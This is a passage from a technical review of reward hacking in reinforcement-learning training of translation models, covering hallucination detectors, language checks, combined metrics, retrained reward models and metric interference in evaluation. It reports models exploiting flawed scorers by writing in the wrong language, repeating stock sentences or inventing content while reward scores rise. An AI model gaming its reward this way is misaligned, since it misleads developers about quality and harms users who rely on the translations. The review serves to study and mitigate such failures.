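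When MetricX was the only reward, the model nearly stopped writing in the requested language. Adding the language check fixed that, and xCOMET rose to 3 to 5 points above the starting model. But spBLEU fell by 3 to 5 points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to over-translation. xCOMET did not reflect this problem. It was about half a point lower with the full reward, so a developer who relied on it would have preferred the version with only MetricX and the language check.

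The full reward raised spBLEU above its starting level and brought the mean length within 5% of the references. This is good evidence that the alignment score helped in a way the language check could not.

However, the lengths do not fully explain what went wrong without it. The starting model's outputs were even longer, averaging 83 tokens, yet its spBLEU was higher. Perhaps a few runaway outputs raised the starting model's average, while the later model padded many translations moderately. Heavier paraphrasing could also have lowered spBLEU. Examining the spread of length ratios and a sample of translations would help separate these explanations.

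The 40-token average under MetricX alone is also ambiguous. It could come from omissions or from switching to English, since tokenisers often split low-resource languages into more tokens than English.

The wrong-language rate was 4.44% with the alignment score and 3.96% without it. If alignment encourages copying, the rate should rise with the score, as it did here, but the difference is small. No run used the alignment score without masking, so the ablation does not show how much MaskLID helped.

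### How much weight to give alignment

Liu and colleagues tried six weights for the alignment score. These are averages over translation from and into the seven languages, on development data:

| Weight | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
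| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

They chose a weight of 20 because it gave the best spBLEU, which they trusted more than the learned metrics for low-resource languages and for models trained on a score related to those metrics. A weight of 5 achieved 80% of the spBLEU gain and had the highest xCOMET score. The metrics rank these two models differently, and only a human comparison could settle which is better.

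At a weight of 25, spBLEU fell by 3 points and xCOMET dropped too. The model may have begun to over-optimise the alignment score, for instance by translating word for word, but with only one run at each weight, the drop could also be due to chance. The best weight, 20, may not suit another model or scorer, since a weight so close to it did much worse.

With the weight at 20, the trained LLaMAX averaged 19.49 spBLEU across all 1,414 directions, up from 17.27. Simple fine-tuning on the best of 32 samples, chosen with the same reward, resembles a single round of RAFT. It reached 18.82, so much of the benefit does not depend on GRPO. The translations' average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model not used in training, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100.

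Native speakers also compared translations from the starting model and the WALAR-trained model, in random order:

| Direction | WALAR better | Tie | Start better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

People can therefore see the improvement, most clearly in Kannada. The study did not include the version without the alignment score, so it supports the reward as a whole but not the alignment score specifically. The largest open disagreement is that xCOMET and spBLEU rank the versions with and without it differently, and the only evidence on this is still from automatic scores.

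### Detecting hallucinations

A hallucination is fluent text that the source does not support. It may be a whole unrelated sentence or a single added phrase. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) includes a Dutch translation in which the model attributed a nuclear missile programme to North Korea, although the English sentence contained only "its". The addition is plausible and could be politically sensitive.

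Some detectors use signals from inside the translation model. A low probability for the whole output can be a sign of hallucination, as can output words that depend little on the source. Vasileva and Sim summarise a comparison by Guerreiro and colleagues in which output probability was the best detector for older translation models and counting repeated sequences was the worst. The QE models tested caught loops but missed fluent text unrelated to the source.

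Output probability would be risky as a training penalty, because over-optimisation makes the rewarded errors more probable, so a hallucination would look less suspicious as it spread. Measuring its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model would avoid this unless that model already assigned it a high probability.

Other detectors convert the source and the translation into one vector each and measure how similar the vectors are. According to *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), several studies found that this similarity detects hallucinations better than metrics like COMET. The paper itself compares the translation with a reference rather than the source. To estimate how similar unrelated sentences are, it shuffles the references and measures the similarity of the mismatched pairs. A developer could do the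 same with source sentences to set a threshold for each language.

Sentence similarity detects small additions poorly, because one extra phrase barely changes the meaning of a long sentence. Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE, a widely used similarity model, inadequate for detecting them. Sentence similarity probably also misses source text copied without translation, since a copy has exactly the same meaning as the source.

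Word-level detectors can find smaller errors. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) trains a classifier for Sinhala-to-English translation that labels each translated word as supported or hallucinated. Flagging a sentence if it contains at least one hallucinated word gave the best results, with F1 scores of 0.950 to 0.961 over three training runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty sentences that are flagged). These scores are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the validation data used to choose the rule.

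A rule that rejects a translation when any single word is flagged also produces more false alarms in longer sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct words, independently of one another, the rule would reject 14% of perfect 30-word translations.

### How often detectors are wrong

Vasileva and Sim, of the translation company Language Weaver, compared two ways to detect added content. One is a QE model that they trained further on artificial examples of additions. The other uses word alignment to flag any two or more consecutive translated words without a match in the source.

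| Test data | Translations with additions | QE model: precision / recall | Alignment: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 translations | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Examples from the company's developers | 239 of 955 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Problems reported during post-editing | 22 of 44 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Small additions, English to Italian | 22 of 197 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

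The WMT24 results overstate how well both detectors work, because the test included no borderline cases. Human raters had scored all the faulty translations between 0 and 10 and all the clean ones 100.

The QE model raised no false alarms but found only 4 of the 22 small additions. Alignment found 17, and the 5 it missed were all one word long, but it also flagged 59 (34%) of the 175 translations without additions.

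Only 3 of those 59 false alarms came from the translator helpfully making something explicit. The rest came from alignment mistakes and ordinary differences between languages. In one sentence, "get" became "avranno a disposizione", roughly "will have at their disposal", and the program did not match all the Italian words with the single English one.

The earlier RAFT formula, 8w(1 − c), gives a rough estimate of the effect on training if c is the detector's recall. For small additions, the share of faulty translations would be multiplied each round by 6.6w with the QE model and 1.8w with alignment. The additions would still spread if they won more than 15% of their groups with the QE model, or 54% with alignment. Alignment is therefore much better at stopping them, but discarding everything it flagged would also remove a third of the good translations.

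WALAR partly avoids this problem by using alignment as a graded score instead of a flag. If the program cannot match an expression, every candidate that uses it loses the same amount, and GRPO cancels the loss by comparing candidates within the group. A bias remains when candidates use different expressions. Vasileva and Sim give the example of "NSW government architect", where the Italian translation correctly expands the abbreviation to "New South Wales". If the program finds three pairs in both versions, WALAR's alignment term is 12 for the expanded version and 15 for one that keeps "NSW". The reward would then favour the version that Italian readers are less likely to understand.

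Another of their test sets, from an older German-to-English system, contains the output "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times for unrelated sources. Vasileva and Sim thought the data looked synthetic, but the repeated sentence closely resembles the hotel-review lines in the corpus that Yan and colleagues used, so a real model may well have produced it. The alignment detector found 61% of the hallucinations in this set and the QE model 25%, which is poor for text that has so little to do with the source.

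### Hallucination detectors in training

Tang and colleagues used a hallucination detector to train a translation model, though not as a penalty subtracted from a reward. Their detector is based on BLASER 2.0-QE, which rates on a scale from 1 to 5 how similar a translation is in meaning to its source. They treat any translation rated 2.5 or lower as a hallucination. Native speakers checked the flagged translations in a development set and confirmed serious errors in 97% of the Chinese translations and 87% of the German.

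They first had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, translate millions of English news sentences into five languages. Whenever the detector flagged an output, they sampled 40 alternatives and used LaBSE to pick the one closest in meaning to the source. If the alternative passed the detector, the two translations became a training pair. Hallucinations were so rare that 10 million sentences yielded only 671 pairs for German.

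The training loss for a good translation g and a hallucinated one h is

−log P(g|x) − log σ( β log( P(g|x) / P(h|x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first term makes the good translation more probable, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The second increases the gap between the two. Tang and colleagues also give pairs with a larger quality difference more weight.

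This cut the average hallucination rate on new sentences from 0.127% to 0.005%. The same detector measured both rates, but a count of repeated sequences also improved. COMET-type scores fell by 1.0 point when the model trained only on these pairs. Adding pairs that reflected general translation quality reduced the drop to 0.2 points and kept the hallucination rate at 0.005%.

An ablation shows that pushing the model away from bad outputs is not always enough. These are the numbers of hallucinations in roughly 470,000 translations into each language:

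| Target language | Start | Comparison term alone | Fine-tuning term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

Training with the comparison term alone worked well in four languages, but about 18% of the Russian translations were hallucinations. This is probably because the term depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the good and bad translations. Training can satisfy it by making both less probable, as long as the bad one's probability falls further, and the lost probability may then go to some other bad output. The fine-tuning term prevents this by keeping the good translation probable. In GRPO, good candidates in the same group have a similar effect, which is another reason why a penalty works only if the group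 contains some.

False alarms made the results worse here too. When Tang and colleagues lowered the threshold to collect more training pairs, the final hallucination rate was 0.018% instead of 0.005%. They conclude that the accuracy of the examples mattered more than their number.

This problem is worse for a penalty because hallucinations are rare. If 0.127% of translations are hallucinations, only about 1% of groups of eight would contain one. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of correct translations would flag at least one in nearly 8% of groups, and about eight in nine of its flags would be wrong. The detector that Tang and colleagues used must raise far fewer false alarms, since most of its flags were correct. But they did not measure how many hallucinations it missed, and a strict threshold may have missed many milder ones.

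About 58% to 86% of the detected hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitive, so a simple repetition check would have found most of them with much less computation. The method's success is weaker evidence that it can detect small, plausible additions, because a rating of overall similarity seldom catches them.

### Language identification for low-resource languages

WALAR depends heavily on GlotLID's accuracy, because wrongly rejecting a good translation lowers its reward from about 15 to −25. Liu and colleagues do not report how often GlotLID rejects correct text, but their results put an upper limit on the rate for some languages. Before WALAR training, GlotLID accepted 99.7% of LLaMAX's translations into English, 98.9% into Russian, 97.2% into Turkish and 95.1% into Hindi. Some of the rejected outputs must have been in the wrong language, so false alarms probably affected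 no more than about 1% of Russian translations and 5% of Hindi ones.

For Swahili, acceptance by GlotLID rose from 83% to nearly 100% during training. Much of this change was probably a real improvement, because spBLEU for translation into Swahili also rose, from 13.2 to 17.2. In principle, though, the model could have learned to write only the kind of Swahili that GlotLID recognises.

Averages over many languages are less informative. For translation from English into all the test languages, acceptance rose from 90.3% to 92.7%. The remaining 7.3% could be real errors spread across the languages, or GlotLID could be rejecting every translation into about seven in every hundred languages and accepting everything else. In those languages, all candidates would receive −25 regardless of quality, so the model would learn nothing from them.

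A developer can test for false alarms before training by running the identifier on human translations in each language. The ablation lists a wrong-language rate of 0.00% for the references, which would be reassuring if it came from such a test, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether it did. If an identifier confuses two closely related languages, accepting either label would prevent most false alarms, but it would also let the model switch from one language to the other undetected.

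The alignment check covers fewer languages than GlotLID. Liu and colleagues excluded target languages that MetricX does not support and languages written without spaces between words, except Chinese, which they split into words with a separate program. Vasileva and Sim expect alignment to be less accurate for low-resource languages, where the underlying language model was trained on less text. An aligner that misses many correct pairs gives noisy scores, and in GRPO that noise can determine which of several similar translations the model learns from.

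## Changing the reward or the objective instead of adding a penalty

A penalty works only on faults that a developer has built a detector for. Other remedies do not need a list of faults. Some make the reward harder to exploit by combining several metrics, scoring individual words or improving the reward model. Others keep the translation model close to human translations or to its starting point.

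### Mixing in training on references

After BLEURT had ruined their English-to-German model, Yan and colleagues looked for ways to keep its benefits without the collapse. One was to continue training on reference translations while also training on the reward. The combined loss is

L = λ · L_MRT + (1 − λ) · L_NLL

where L_MRT is the MRT loss and L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the reference, which ordinary fine-tuning lowers. A model that writes the same hotel review for every source gives the words of the reference very low probabilities, so its loss is high.

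Giving the likelihood term more weight made the other metrics fall less. The best results came with λ at 0.6 and 0.4, where BLEU stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. Yan and colleagues also looked at pure MRT early in training, before the collapse. It had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE by more than the combined loss did, but BLEU and BERTScore had fallen, so only human ratings could show which of these models translated better.

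The two weights suit BLEURT's scale. If the reward's scale were 25 times as wide, the same λ would give the reward 25 times as much influence relative to the references.

This remedy needs parallel text, so developers who have only monolingual text cannot use it. *GRRM* adds a likelihood term on the model's own outputs when their advantage is positive, so it needs no reference translations. This term can stabilise training, but it also reinforces outputs that the reward model overrates.

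### Combining several metrics

Yan and colleagues also tried combining BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. Neither combination led to a collapse. The entropy of the output sentences was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits with either combination, the same as for the human translations.

The stock sentences had gone, but entropy does not measure translation quality. The other metrics give some evidence of it. With BLEURT and COMET as the reward, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5% and BLEU held steady, whereas training on COMET alone had lowered BLEU by 15%. The BLEU result is the more useful evidence because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE is closely related to it.

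BLEURT and BERTScore both use the language model BERT, and their scores correlate strongly, yet they worked well as a combined reward. When BLEURT alone was the reward, BERTScore fell below zero. A second metric therefore helps if it gives low scores to the outputs that the first one overrates, even if the two usually agree.

Feng and colleagues also trained their small English-to-Chinese model on the sum of BLEU and CometKiwi. It scored 36.3 on BLEU, compared with 33.7 when BLEU was the only reward, and 65.1 on CometKiwi, compared with 69.8 when CometKiwi was the only reward. On xCOMET, which was in none of these rewards, the model trained on the sum ended 5 points above its starting score, while the one trained on BLEU alone ended slightly below it.

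Ye and colleagues made a similar change after their COMET-type reward had driven BLEU down. When they added BLEU to the reward, both metrics rose in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training can therefore improve both metrics at once, but neither was an independent check once both were part of the reward. A summed reward also depends on the scales of its parts, so MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately.

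### Blind spots that metrics share

Suppose metric i gives a translation the score

rᵢ = q + s + eᵢ

where q is the true quality, s is an error that all the metrics make and eᵢ is an error peculiar to metric i. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, averaging four metrics halves their standard deviation. It leaves s exactly as it was, so training can still raise the average by finding translations with a large s.

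*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the reward models are unbiased and their errors are independent, the true reward of the trained model approaches the best attainable value as the number of reward models, n, grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n. This guarantee does not cover errors that the reward models share. Penalising translations on which the metrics disagree would not help with shared errors either, because disagreement reveals only the errors that are not shared (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

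The faulty Chinese translations of the sentence about USA Gymnastics illustrate both cases. If MetricX is rescaled to 0–100 and averaged with xCOMET, the scores are:

| Output | MetricX, rescaled | xCOMET | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean instead of Chinese | 90.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| The translation written twice | 88.4 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Invented clause | 91.8 | 81.1 | 86.4 |

The translation with the invented clause ranks first under MetricX alone but last when the two scores are averaged. The Korean text now ranks first because both scorers rate it highly. Adding chrF with a Chinese reference would lower its score, since Korean and Chinese texts have few characters in common.

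Experiments on general language models show the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs. Some forms of reward hacking survived because all the reward models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems with a group of evaluators had a smoother reward curve than one trained with a single evaluator, but late in training its accuracy still fell while the reward rose.

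Translation metrics may be especially prone to this problem, given how much training data they share.

### TranslateGemma's five rewards

Google's TranslateGemma shows how a current system combines rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes what each of its five rewards judges:

| Reward | What it judges | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without a reference | overall quality | whole output |
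| AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on MQM ratings | errors and their severity | marked words |
| chrF, multiplied by two | character overlap with a reference | whole output |
| Naturalness judge | phrases that a native speaker would not write | marked words |
| General reward model | reasoning, following instructions and multilingual ability | whole output |

Training assigns the whole output's advantage to every token, adds the advantages from the marked words, and normalises the sum across the batch.

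chrF is the only one of the five that involves no neural network, but it is less independent than it looks. Its references are synthetic. Google had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each source and used MetricX-24 to select the best. chrF therefore rewards similarity to text that MetricX-24 had already rated highly. It should still give low scores to wrong-language output, as long as the references are in the right language.

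Professional translators marked errors in the output of the largest TranslateGemma model and of Gemma 3, the model it started from. TranslateGemma had clearly fewer or milder errors in seven of ten language directions and did about as well as Gemma 3 in the two directions into German. It did worse from Japanese into English, where the error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4. Google traced this to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common.

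Yan and colleagues cite earlier research that found COMET insensitive to names and numbers, so over-optimisation of the learned rewards is a plausible cause. Supervised fine-tuning is also a plausible cause. The report compares Gemma 3 only with the finished model, which had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It includes no ablation that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning or of any of the five rewards.

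*ExTrans* (2025), another translation system with several rewards, does test the effect of removing individual rewards. Removing CometKiwi from the reward lowered the CometKiwi score from 74.2 to 60.3, and removing a reward based on comparison with a stronger model's translation lowered GPT-4o's ratings. The CometKiwi result mainly confirms that training on a metric improves a model's score on that metric.

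### Rewards for individual words

A single score for a sentence does not identify the words that lowered it. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each token a reward that depends on the severity of the error it belongs to, which xCOMET marks as minor, major or critical. A version of PPO then updates the model token by token.

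They compared this with PPO on xCOMET's sentence score, after fine-tuning NLLB on parallel text:

| Direction | COMET: fine-tuned | Sentence reward | Token reward | chrF: fine-tuned | Sentence reward | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 87.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| German to English | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| English to French | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 60.1 |
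| French to English | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

Token rewards gave the best COMET score in every direction, but chrF fell by about 7 points in the two French ones. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training on token-level features reduced character-level accuracy. But BLEU rose in both directions, which is odd because it also measures overlap with the reference. The drop in chrF also appeared in a run whose other scores had barely moved. It would be worth inspecting the outputs and recalculating chrF before treating the drop as a loss of quality.

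The numbers assigned to each severity mattered a great deal. Only one of five choices clearly improved English-to-French COMET over the fine-tuned model's 86.0:

| Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that gradual steps work better than abrupt ones. The sign of the rewards could also encourage longer or shorter outputs. In the best version, even a token in a critical error adds 1 to the total, so ten invented words still raise it slightly. If correct tokens score zero and errors lose points, stopping early can raise the total, because omitted words can't be marked as errors. Ramos and colleagues expect PPO's clipping to reduce the advantage of longer outputs, but clipping only limits the size of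 each update. Developers using such rewards should monitor the length ratio.

Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German examples. Token and sentence rewards scored about the same, at 61.5 and 62.2 out of 100, and both scored higher than fine-tuning alone, at 59.4. In a second test, with longer texts and a larger translation model called Tower, token rewards scored 82.6, 2.3 points higher than sentence rewards. The gain was largest for the longest texts.

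This is good evidence for more precise feedback on long texts, but these experiments did not test whether such feedback prevents a collapse. Token rewards also miss any errors that xCOMET misses, so text in the wrong language may get few error marks.

### Retraining the reward model

A reward model can be accurate at the start of training but become unreliable as the translator changes. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Chinese-to-English video subtitles. The researchers trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model they wanted to improve. The reward model picked GPT-4o's version 99.5% of the time.

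They then trained Qwen with GRPO on this reward. The reward rose steadily, but the model began to add content not in the source, and it ended up worse than a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations of the same texts. Translation lengths looked normal, so a length check would probably have missed the problem. The gap between the two models' translations, as rated by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened.

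RIVAL alternates between two steps:

1. Train the reward model to score the stronger translations above the translator's latest output, mixed with some output from earlier rounds.
2. Train the translator with GRPO to raise its score from the updated reward model.

If the translator learns to add invented content, examples of it appear among the rejected translations in the next comparison, and the reward model can learn to score them lower, though the fault can spread until then. The reward model also learns whatever distinguishes GPT-4o's translations, which may include style as well as accuracy.

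The first round is the same as ordinary training with a fixed reward model. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's accuracy ratings and CometKiwi changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.5 |

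Retraining the reward model once helped considerably, but accuracy fell in the third round while CometKiwi kept rising. Li and colleagues think a reward based only on comparisons leaves the translation model too much freedom, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. This requires reference translations during training, but not when scoring new output.

The original version lowered BLEU on English-to-Chinese news translation from 33.3 to 30.1 between the first and third rounds, while CometKiwi rose. With the BLEU prediction, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and CometKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. The final model slightly outperformed fine-tuning on both metrics. Translation between English and German, which was not in the training, got somewhat worse, but less than it did after fine-tuning.

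The method takes a lot of compute because the reward model has 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the translator, and needs retraining every round. GPT-4o supplied both the target translations and the ratings for the subtitles, so a human evaluation would be a fairer test of those gains.

### Scoring candidates as a group

Most reward models score each candidate separately. A general-purpose model used as a judge often gives several candidates full marks, which leaves GRPO no difference between them to learn from. In one example from *GRRM*, a Chinese restaurant offer means "25% off". Scored separately, the translations "25% off" and "75% off" both got 10 out of 10. When the judge scored them together, the correct translation got 10 and the wrong one got 1.

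GRRM is a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reads the source and all the candidates together, writes a comparison, then ranks the candidates and scores each one. It was trained on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples ranked by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It needs no human ratings, and it doesn't need reference translations when it scores a group.

The researchers used it to train a translation model that reasons before answering, and compared it with four other rewards. One of these, a pairwise-trained model, was trained on pairs of translations to score the better one higher, but it scores each new candidate separately. Another, a separate judge, writes its reasoning and then scores one candidate at a time. The figures are ratings out of 100 by a large language model, and the last column averages seven European languages.

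| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT, with references | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Pairwise-trained model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Separate judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With the separate judge as the reward, the translator mostly answered in English, whatever language the user had requested. The pairwise-trained model caused the same fault, but less severely. Both rewards looked successful for translation into English, where English output is correct. GRRM avoided the problem, although its training data also covered only Chinese and English. BLEURT came within 2 points of GRRM for the seven other languages, so a developer with reference translations may not need a specially trained reward model.

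In another experiment, with a translator that does not write out its reasoning, training with the pairwise-trained model raised the translator's rating for the seven languages from 75.3 to 78.2. Training with the separate judge still led to a collapse, to 7.1. The difference between the two experiments may be due to the reasoning or to the data, since the translator without reasoning had first been fine-tuned on many languages and the other only on Chinese and English.

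Accuracy on existing translations would not have predicted which reward was safe to train against. The pairwise-trained model ranked human-rated translations correctly 62.1% of the time, close to GRRM's 64.4% and better than the 60.2% of a large version of CometKiwi. RIVAL's first reward model was 99.5% accurate and still failed in training.

Group scoring also has drawbacks. GRRM writes out a comparison for each group, which takes more computation than running a metric such as CometKiwi. Its scores are also relative, so the best of several bad translations can get a high score. A developer can still penalise flagged outputs by giving them a fixed score below the others, but cannot measure a stable score difference to subtract as a penalty.

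### Staying close to the starting model

The KL term restrains good and bad changes alike. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible solution is

P*(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where P₀ is the starting model. Suppose 1% of its outputs contain a fault that raises their reward by 0.5. With β at 0.5, the fault's share grows to 2.7%, and with β at 0.1 it grows to 60%. A genuine improvement that starts at 1% and raises the reward by 0.5 is held back to exactly the same extent.

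The term works best against outputs that the starting model almost never produces. With β at 0.1, a bizarre sentence with the same lead in reward and a starting probability of one in a billion stays below one in a million.

RIVAL's first reward model encouraged invented content despite the KL term. Outside translation, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking without a KL term and with each of four KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Feng and colleagues left the KL term out because it restricted the range of response lengths their model explored.

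How the term changes over time may also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradually lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the fixed copy with the current model worked better still. These results come from general language models. In translation, if an error had already begun to spread, a reset could also make it part of the new starting point.

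Early stopping depends on a trustworthy score for choosing the checkpoint. In the subtitle experiment, choosing by CometKiwi would have meant stopping RIVAL after its third round, while choosing by GPT-4o's accuracy rating would have meant stopping after the second. A model that translates in many directions also has no single best point to stop. In He and colleagues' collapsed run with COMET-QE-DA, stopping earlier would have lost some of the improvement in English-to-Ukrainian translation.

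Neither method corrects the reward. At best, they preserve the improvement made before the scorer's errors began to dominate training, whereas a better reward can allow useful training to continue.

### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | References | Human labels | Extra computation | Failure it stopped in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | needed | none beyond the metric's | little | collapse under BLEURT |
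| Combined metrics | needed for BLEU, chrF, BLEURT and BERTScore | ratings for learned metrics | one more scorer per candidate | stock sentences; falling BLEU under a COMET-type reward |
| Token rewards | optional | marked errors to train xCOMET | about 390 times as long per token as BLEU | none tested |
| RIVAL | strong translations, from people or a model | none required | a large reward model, retrained each round | falling BLEU, once the reward model also predicted it |
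| GRRM | none | none | a written comparison per group | switching to English |
| KL term | none | none | a second copy of the translator | none in the experiments above |
| Early stopping | needed for a check with BLEU or chrF | none required | regular testing | loses less quality, but leaves the cause in place |

A likelihood term or an overlap metric such as chrF is the easiest of these options to try for a developer with parallel text. With only monolingual text, adding a language or length check takes far less work than building a new reward model and directly targets the most common collapses. RIVAL and GRRM are more attractive for subtler errors that have no reliable detector.

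Most of these methods can be combined with a penalty. WALAR combines a QE model, word alignment and a language check, and GRRM's translator was trained with a mild penalty on excessive length. Few experiments compare one of these methods directly with a penalty, as was done for MO-GRPO and a language penalty. The experiments with RIVAL, token rewards and GRRM did not test such a penalty as an alternative.

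## Testing whether training improved the translations

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the trained model still needs testing, and the metrics used to train it cannot test it impartially. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for training a model with GRPO to translate software manuals along with their XML markup. Rewarding BLEU produced the largest gain in BLEU, and rewarding markup that matched the reference produced the largest gain in matching markup. These gains show that the training worked as intended, but the translations may still be no better for readers.

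### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when researchers evaluate a system with the same metric that shaped it, or a related one. The interference is direct if the metric is used to pick the final translation from several candidates, and indirect if it influences the model's weights, as a reward does. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more.

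They tested one case of each, translating between English and German and between English and Chinese. For indirect interference, they trained small Gemma models on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the highest scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. From English into Chinese, training on the pairs selected with CometKiwi raised all nine test scores, including BLEU, which went from 21.7 to 26.2, so the improvement was probably real. However, on each of the three metrics, the model trained on pairs selected with that metric scored highest, so none of the three was a fair test of which selection was best.

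For direct interference, they used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The translation model writes 20 candidates, a metric scores each one using the others as references, and the candidate with the best average score becomes the output. The table shows the change in English-to-Chinese scores from ordinary decoding. A negative change in MetricX is an improvement.

| Metric that picks the output | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
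|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +0.68 | −0.10 | −3.48 | −4.25 |
| BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.34 | −0.11 | −4.32 | −5.32 |

Learned metrics can share the same errors, so if a developer picks outputs with COMET, better scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX may not be three independent confirmations that the translations improved.

The distortion is clearer in the scores for individual translations. When Pombal and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without using any metric to pick outputs, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of translations. When they picked the smaller model's outputs with COMET, translations whose chrF scores stayed the same gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Between two ordinary systems, a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the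 higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Picking outputs with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, but less strongly.

Human ratings confirmed that COMET's scores were too high. At WMT in 2024, automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding, first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. A reward influences the output less directly than MBR decoding does, but it can change a model's output much more than choosing among 20 candidates can, as the BLEURT-trained model's hotel reviews show.

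### Correcting the scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST. It estimates what COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not helped to produce it:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, a standard statistical model made of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
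3. For the system under test, replace each COMET score with the forest's prediction.

If COMET has risen much more than expected from the other metrics, the predicted score is lower than the actual one. The method needs no human ratings.

They tested it on the 2024 WMT systems by comparing Tower-v2 with each rival. For each pair of systems, they calculated a p-value, p_h, for the hypothesis that people prefer one of them, and another, p_m, for the hypothesis that the metric scores that same system higher. The metric's accuracy is the average of 1 − |p_h − p_m| over the pairs, so a pair lowers it most when the human ratings and the metric scores give strong evidence for opposite systems. AutoRank, in the table, is WMT's method of combining several metrics.

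| Method | Accuracy, all rivals | Accuracy, strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

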